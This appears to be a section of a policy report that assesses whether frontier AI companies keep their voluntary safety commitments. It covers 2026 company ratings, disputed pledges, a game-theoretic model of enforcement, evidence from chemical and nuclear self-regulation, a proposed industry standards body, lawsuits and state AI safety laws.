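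A published framework may also fall short of what the company promised. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met their Seoul commitments. Cohere's framework is the clearest example in METR's later comparison. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are reasonable concerns for a company that sells to businesses. But Cohere had also promised at Seoul to define when a severe risk would be intolerable, and METR found no capability thresholds in its framework and no conditions for halting development or release.

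Companies must then follow the frameworks they have published. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still doing so two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey, which is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

### Company ratings in 2026

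The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter control of powerful AI, grades the leading developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 grades, its staff gathered public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six results.

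| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
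| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Yes |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to red-teaming because it covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and bug bounties. OpenAI narrowly ranked first in this category because it ran a broad set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. The reviewers found large gaps in xAI's tests, including no data on automated AI research. They also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

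A low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, because the reviewers compared companies with their own idea of good practice, and only a few of the 37 indicators concern voluntary commitments. DeepSeek got an F, but it never promised at Seoul to publish a framework. Mistral did promise, and it ranked below both of the companies in the table that had not signed. With only nine companies, this proves little about the effect of signing, but it shows that a customer could not have used the list of signatories as a guide to safety.

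The choice of reviewers also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them are well known for their concern about advanced AI. A different panel might have given higher grades, particularly on plans for controlling superhuman systems, where no company got better than a D+. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades. Wang and colleagues, using a different method and older evidence, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well ahead of Meta.

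Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to build in. It added that open models are a check on a few companies that would otherwise decide in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework. Meta published one in 2025, when it was also releasing the weights of its leading models.

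The index also has newer evidence on the 2023 promise to share information. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kinds. The companies may well have kept this promise, and secrecy about unfixed vulnerabilities makes sense, but the only public evidence is the forum's own statement.

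Developers seem to have less settled practices for sharing information with governments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, although California law now requires it to report the most serious ones.

### Disputed and broken promises

#### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. The company said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. It published a short model card about three weeks later and more detail in late April.

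In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments. It had promised the White House a report on each significant public release, but neither that promise nor the Seoul text set a deadline. Its use of the label "experimental" is a less persuasive defence, because the label does not make a model safer for the public. For those three weeks, people could use the model but could not read how Google had tested it, and a report is most useful to outsiders before a model is widely used.

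#### OpenAI's computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spent over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the group's requests and never given it anything close to 20%.

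OpenAI told US senators that summer that it had always meant its pledge of computing power to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement introduced the team and the computing power together, so most readers would have thought the computing power was for the team. The broader reading is possible, but it makes the pledge very hard to check, because a company can describe a lot of ordinary work as safety research.

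OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power has since grown tenfold, the promised amount is only 2% of the new total. The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge as the company interprets it. It does not appear to have published the figures needed to check whether it has done so.

#### xAI's missed dates

xAI had only a draft framework when the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025. The company wrote in it that it would publish a revised version within three months, then let that date pass as well. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the finished Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after xAI's own. In the meantime, in July, xAI had released a new flagship model, Grok 4.

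xAI's breach is clearer than Google's or OpenAI's because both dates were explicit. xAI seems to have offered no public explanation. The delay was not very long, and Mistral and Z.ai have done worse by publishing no framework. But the delay still matters because developers are supposed to set their rules before their next powerful model is ready.

#### The pause pledges of 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger point. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, a change Anthropic made in February 2026. The reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

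These rewrites do not in themselves break the Seoul agreement, which lets companies change their approach if they explain why. But the companies also promised in Seoul to hold back a model that is too risky, and they made no exception for cases where a competitor is reckless. A developer that went ahead with such a model because its rivals would do so anyway would struggle to show that it was both keeping its Seoul promise and following its new framework.

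The complaint is that the four developers removed the obligation before anyone could test whether they would keep it. None of this proves that any of them has passed a danger point and carried on.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that no company offered to go first, and that the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

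### A limit that cost Anthropic a contract

In the best-documented case of a developer losing business to keep a safety limit, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The company could have kept the customer by quietly reinterpreting its limits.

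Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a voluntary limit can hold under pressure. It is weaker evidence that developers will keep their promises on testing and release, because Anthropic was restricting how a customer could use a finished model. Holding back a new flagship model while competitors released theirs might cost a developer far more than losing one contract.

Anthropic also found it hard to know whether its limits were working. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

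## Can commitments hold when nobody can enforce them?

The main criticism of voluntary commitments is that a company can gain by breaking its promise, especially if its rivals keep theirs. Economists study such problems as games, in which each player's result also depends on what the others do.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have promised to let outsiders test every new model for three months before release. Keeping the promise is costly because a model earns nothing during testing. Each company must decide whether to keep the promise or quietly drop it, without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

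| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B keeps the promise, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it and launching first. If B drops the promise, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore gains 1 by dropping the promise whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop the promise and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept it.

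Now suppose outsiders have a probability q of catching a company that drops its promise, and a company that is caught loses an amount F. A company that drops its promise then loses qF on average. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and an average of 4 − qF by dropping it. If B drops its promise, A gets 1 by keeping its own and an average of 2 − qF by dropping it. In both cases, A does at least as well by keeping its promise when qF is at least 1.

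If outsiders catch only one breach in ten, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if the loss from being caught is at least 10, more than twice the best payoff in the table. If they catch half, a loss of 2 is enough. If the loss is only 0.5, the promise isn't worth keeping even if they catch every breach.

Outside testing raises the chance of finding a breach (q), while laws, customers and reputation raise what a company loses if one is found (F). The expected penalty is q times F, so improving one achieves little while the other is close to zero. Better auditing reduced pollution in Gujarat, where the regulator already had the power to close factories. In AI, by contrast, testers have learned to find more, but it is often unclear what a company would lose if they found a breach.

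In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

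Reputation may be a weaker penalty than it seems. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. If one developer's accident does 10 units of damage to public trust, and ten companies share the loss equally, the careless developer loses only 1 unit.

#### What the game leaves out

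Real developers deal with each other repeatedly, which makes promises easier to sustain. Suppose each company keeps its promise until it notices the other breaking theirs, and then drops it for good. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 each round until its rival notices, and only 2 in every round after that. If the rival always notices, keeping the promise is the better choice as long as a company values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If the rival notices only one breach in ten, the company has to value the next round at least 91% as much. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that the rival notices a breach. Outside testing can therefore help even when nobody imposes a fine, provided rivals learn the results.

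This works less well if a company thinks its next model could give it a permanent lead, since it then has little reason to care about later rounds. Developers who expect AI to speed up their own research may think this way.

Some companies also value safety for its own sake. If keeping the promise is worth an extra v to a company, it will keep it when v + qF is at least 1, so it needs no enforcement if v alone is at least 1. But a rival might still break the promise, take the company's customers and leave it with less influence over the industry.

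Or a company might value safety mainly when everyone practises it. If both companies would get 5 instead of 3 when both keep the promise, each does best by copying the other. The problem is then trust more than temptation, and a reliable way to check on each other might be enough to make the promise hold. Anthropic's promises to delay a model under certain conditions make more sense in this version of the game, since one of those promises depends on whether its rivals are being careful.

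Testers can also accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. If they do so with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)F ≥ 1, because a company that keeps its promise now risks the penalty too. With q at 0.6, the loss F must be at least about 1.7 if there are no false accusations, and at least 2.5 if f is 0.2. This matters for AI because competent red teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

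The numbers in the table are illustrative. If dropping the promise gained a company 5 instead of 1, the expected penalty would have to be five times as large. The table also covers only the two companies, so "2, 2" could describe a slightly worse year for both or a disaster for the public.

### Evidence from other industries

The closest thing to a test of this argument comes from the US chemical industry. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One board member described the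 association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By law, the plants had to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

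Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster than non-members. In one set of estimates, members improved more slowly. In another, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, membership made no significant difference.

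Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that are hard to measure. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking at a company's other plants. If Dow joined because of political pressure on its New Jersey plant, its Louisiana plant would become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable non-members. In several estimates, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9% relative to plant size, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress.

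The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year over the same period, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own property, while other people bear much of the harm from pollution. AI developers may likewise work harder to stop a model leaking their customers' data than to stop it helping someone attack a stranger.

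#### Adding outside certification

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to hire accredited outside auditors to certify them, and to renew the certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

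These results suggest that hiring an auditor is not enough, though they don't prove that certification had no effect, since a study can miss a small one. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explained in a 2013 draft, the certificates showed that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not that its emissions were below any particular level. The White House Accord could have the same weakness, because its auditors are to check whether a company's controls work as intended.

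Outside certification has had better results elsewhere. ISO 14001 is a voluntary international standard for environmental management, and companies can ask auditors to certify that they meet it. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) studied over 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 facilities and found that joining also improved compliance with government regulations. Vidovic and colleagues describe other studies of the standard with weaker results. It is unclear why ISO 14001 did better than certified Responsible Care, since auditors checked management systems and the law limited pollution in both cases.

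#### The nuclear exception

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

They also describe conditions that most industries lack. The institute had few members, and government regulation reduced the competition between them. It could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

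In the game's terms, weaker competition reduced the gain from cheating, the institute's inspections raised the chance of detection, and the commission provided a large penalty. The evidence that the institute itself made the difference is less rigorous than the evidence on chemicals because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, nearly all companies in concentrated industries tend to join such programmes at once, which leaves no comparison group.

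| Programme | Who checked | Possible penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | The companies themselves | Expulsion, never used | No faster fall in pollution than at non-members; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Accredited auditors, who examined management systems | Loss of certificate or membership | No clear further effect on emissions or accidents |
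| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors, who examined management systems | Loss of certificate | Lower emissions and better legal compliance in two studies; weaker results in others |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute, backed by a federal regulator | Shutdown by the regulator | Highly successful according to Rees, with no comparison group |

Frontier AI, like the nuclear industry, has few leading companies, but they compete much harder, and no federal regulator can shut down a model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a reactor. Frontier AI also lacks the years of compulsory, comparable data that the chemical industry had. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Outsiders might therefore take much longer to notice if a voluntary AI programme made no difference.

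### Other objections and their replies

#### Vague promises

Responsible Care required members to reduce waste continually but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Even a tester with full access cannot prove that a company broke a promise this vague, so q stays low.

Developers could make exact commitments about procedure while the science remains unsettled. A company could name its tester, guarantee six weeks of access or set a date for publication. Developers can reasonably leave some danger thresholds open, on the grounds that nobody knows enough to write a precise one for a model that does not yet exist and that a test fixed today may be useless in a year.

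#### Promises a company can rewrite

Even the best testers cannot catch a developer breaking a promise if it changes the promise first. The only penalty is whatever trust the developer loses by making the change. Public criticism of Anthropic's February rewrite did the company some harm, but such criticism is a much smaller risk than a fine or a ban on release.

Companies would probably make fewer and weaker promises if they could never revise them, and some revisions add safeguards. A notice period would preserve most of their freedom to revise. If a developer had to publish a change 90 days before it took effect, and apply the old rule to any model already in training, it could still correct a mistake but could not easily loosen a rule to release a particular model.

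#### Companies that never sign

A company outside an agreement can take customers from companies that keep it, as in the "4, 1" result of the game. This is a serious problem if the outsider's models are nearly as good.

An agreement can also affect companies that do not join. After Responsible Care began, non-members started to improve faster while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. The same might happen to an AI developer whose customers ask why it has not signed, though a foreign company with few American customers would feel less pressure. A national law has a similar limit, since it cannot easily stop a developer abroad from training a model. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has proposed having leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models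 before release. This would address the problem directly if the companies agreed.

#### Promises that delay a law

Companies may make promises partly so that politicians feel less need to act. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite earlier research, based on confidential industry documents, that described Responsible Care as a publicity effort to hold off regulation.

If that was the aim, it had limited success. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Nobody can say whether these laws would have come sooner without the programme.

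The concern still applies to AI, where developers could release several generations of models during a two-year delay. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Some developers say they want both. In September 2026, OpenAI backed a House bill that would require outside evaluators inside frontier developers. That support makes it harder to treat every commitment as an attempt to avoid regulation, although a company may support one bill and lobby against a stricter one.

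### The case for making promises anyway

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six approaches to governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and US regulation of medical devices. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers had the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost included them because they were the arrangement in operation for the most capable systems. Removing them would not by itself produce a better arrangement.

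Voluntary commitments can take effect quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on safety on 12 September 2026, and six companies signed the White House Accord 17 days later. Legislatures rarely act that fast. Quick agreements tend to leave difficult questions open, as the accord did, and a company can abandon its commitments just as quickly. But speed is valuable when a new model may pose a danger that nobody had planned for.

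Developers also have much of the necessary expertise. They can see how a model behaves during training and which safeguards slow it down, so they may write more workable rules than officials without that access. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing. He prefers this to a regulator under White House control. A private body would be better protected from a president who wanted to favour one company, but its independence from the developers would still depend on who paid for it and chose its leaders.

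Voluntary commitments can serve as trials of rules before legislators write them into law. If several companies try different ways of testing a safeguard, a government can base its requirements on the one that works. AISI's work on best practice has a similar aim. Such trials only work if companies publish enough about their failures for others to learn from them, and companies have less reason to publicise failures than successes.

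Perhaps the strongest argument for voluntary commitments in the United States is that the federal government has been reluctant to regulate. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). For Americans who want federal safeguards this year, the only alternative to a voluntary commitment may therefore be nothing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

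These are good reasons to make promises, but not to rely on them for the most dangerous models. A developer's expertise helps it write a sensible rule, but does not reduce its temptation to break the rule when a rival is about to launch.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that might make their promises harder to break. The plan began with an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed a US-led organisation, funded by the developers, that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

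#### The FINRA model

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. The industry pays for it, but its power comes from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong, so a broker cannot just leave when a rule becomes inconvenient. FINRA can fine members that break its rules or expel them, which can end their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and has to approve most of its rule changes.

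In the game's terms, FINRA's inspectors raise q and its legal powers raise F. An AI version could also make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, because developers would pay into a common fund instead of each hiring its own tester. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract good staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. But if three companies provided most of the money, the body might still hesitate to anger any one of them.

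The government seemed interested at first. Within a week of the essay, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such a body's effectiveness would depend on design choices being made at the time.

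#### Losing the government's backing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's public call for coordination, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies.

Other developers objected. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House Accord, which he helped draft, lets each company hire its own auditor. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

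Gomez competes with these companies, but his concern is reasonable. If every new model had to pass tests costing $5 million, the expense would be small for Google but large for a start-up. The body could reduce this problem by charging according to company size and testing only models that might be dangerous. It could also give smaller developers a share of the votes.

The companies then planned to go ahead without government oversight, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

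According to later reports that Stan cites, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. An auditor that the authority could disqualify would have a reason not to be too lenient, and common definitions would make it easier to compare one company's tests with another's.

But the plan does not yet set out how the authority would enforce its rules. Without a law behind it, the authority would need to bind its members with contracts that carry penalties, or persuade large customers and insurers to require its approval. Otherwise a company that failed a test could resign and release the model anyway. The plan would then resemble Responsible Care, though with better inspectors, and Meta or xAI could choose not to join.

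#### The antitrust dispute

Agreements between rivals also carry a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

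The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. A court would have to decide whether these statements amounted to an agreement. Executives can share an opinion without promising anything, and companies may each slow down for their own reasons. But a public exchange between the heads of the leading developers is harder to defend than four separate decisions would be.

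Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said that officials would not need to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work.

They may both be right, because the risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Developers that agree to use the same test for biological weapons can still compete on price, quality and speed, but an agreement to delay new models restricts what customers can buy, and US courts treat limits on output much more harshly. A good motive may not make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

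Rivals who make a private agreement need a credible penalty for breaking it, but King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. The more power an industry authority had to stop a company from releasing a model, the more it might look like an agreement to limit competition.

Government supervision would help with both problems. Courts have protected some of the securities industry's own rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. The planned authority gave up federal oversight, so it may have lost legal protection as well as a source of power. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reported that the body might need a law to avoid competition problems.

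The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects on safety grounds to letting private agreements between powerful companies control AI safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not oppose the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to develop rules. If a government required every developer to run the same tests, the companies would not need to agree on tests among themselves.

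## When does a voluntary commitment become binding?

A developer's promise can gain legal force in three ways. Courts and regulators can treat a broken promise as deception or as a breach of contract. Legislators can require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A regulator can accept a voluntary code as a way to comply with a law that already binds the developer. No frontier developer appears to have paid a penalty yet for breaking a safety promise.

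### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under a law that predates AI by decades. In a 1983 policy statement it explained what it has to prove:

- the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead customers;
- a customer acting reasonably could have understood it that way;
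- the point was material, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone suffered harm.

Suppose a developer's website states that outside experts test every model before release, but the company then releases a model that no outsider has seen. The FTC would have a good case, because the claim is specific and false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. It would have almost no case over "we take safety seriously", which is too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. Promises about the future are also hard to enforce. A company that sincerely promised in 2023 to test its 2026 models did not lie if it later changed its mind. The FTC would need evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it went on advertising the promise after it stopped keeping it.

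The FTC has often used this law against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The nearest AI case may be the FTC's 2024 complaint against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and IntelliVision settled. But that case concerned a product's accuracy. No US agency or court appears to have enforced a frontier developer's promise about testing or release.

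States have similar laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, alleging that the company pursued profit despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT. The department also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) listed the suit in June, and noted that Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission as a nonprofit had failed.

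A plaintiff in Hawaii has come closer to asking a court to enforce particular safety promises. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff's account in Scientific American, describes a suit that seeks a pause until OpenAI restores its pledge of 20% of resources for safety research and carries out its published safety framework. The claims include public nuisance, and no court appears to have ordered the pause.

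### Investors and contracts

Investors have stronger rights than customers in one respect. When a US company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic is preparing such a sale. If it falsely claimed in its registration statement that it had followed its safety framework, shareholders who lost money could sue. For most later statements, they would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Shareholders would also have little basis to sue over a breach that endangered the public but did not affect the share price.

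A public promise is not usually a contract, because nobody gives the developer anything in return for it. It can become one if a large customer writes it into a purchase agreement. Officials can also ask for it in exchange for something the developer wants. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its corporate restructuring. One of its commitments to them was that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee has no duty to use this power.

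### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. They list five practices as unlawful, including work on AI that improves itself and work on AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

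*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) draws much of its evidence from the companies' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's amended share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic has good reason to give investors such warnings, because they make it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid a risk. The plaintiffs use the same warning as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger and carried on.

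The nonprofits argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. They want development to stop whether or not any company has broken a commitment, and they are not asking the court to enforce one.

The claims face at least two obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting resources to counter the practice it is challenging. The bigger obstacle is that no statute clearly forbids a company from building an advanced model, so the court would have to derive a ban from more general rules. Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

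### Three state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice voluntarily, but made them mandatory because some developers were not reporting enough to protect the public. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), repeat much of the wording.

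| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A framework, any material change to it within 30 days, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
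| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

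In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties. New York and Illinois also state that their acts give private citizens no right to sue.

California law requires the report on each new model to come out no later than the model itself and to summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. A delay like Google's three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break this law if the model were large enough. Calling the release experimental would not obviously help, because the law covers any release that lets outsiders use the model, unless the release is mainly for developing or evaluating it.

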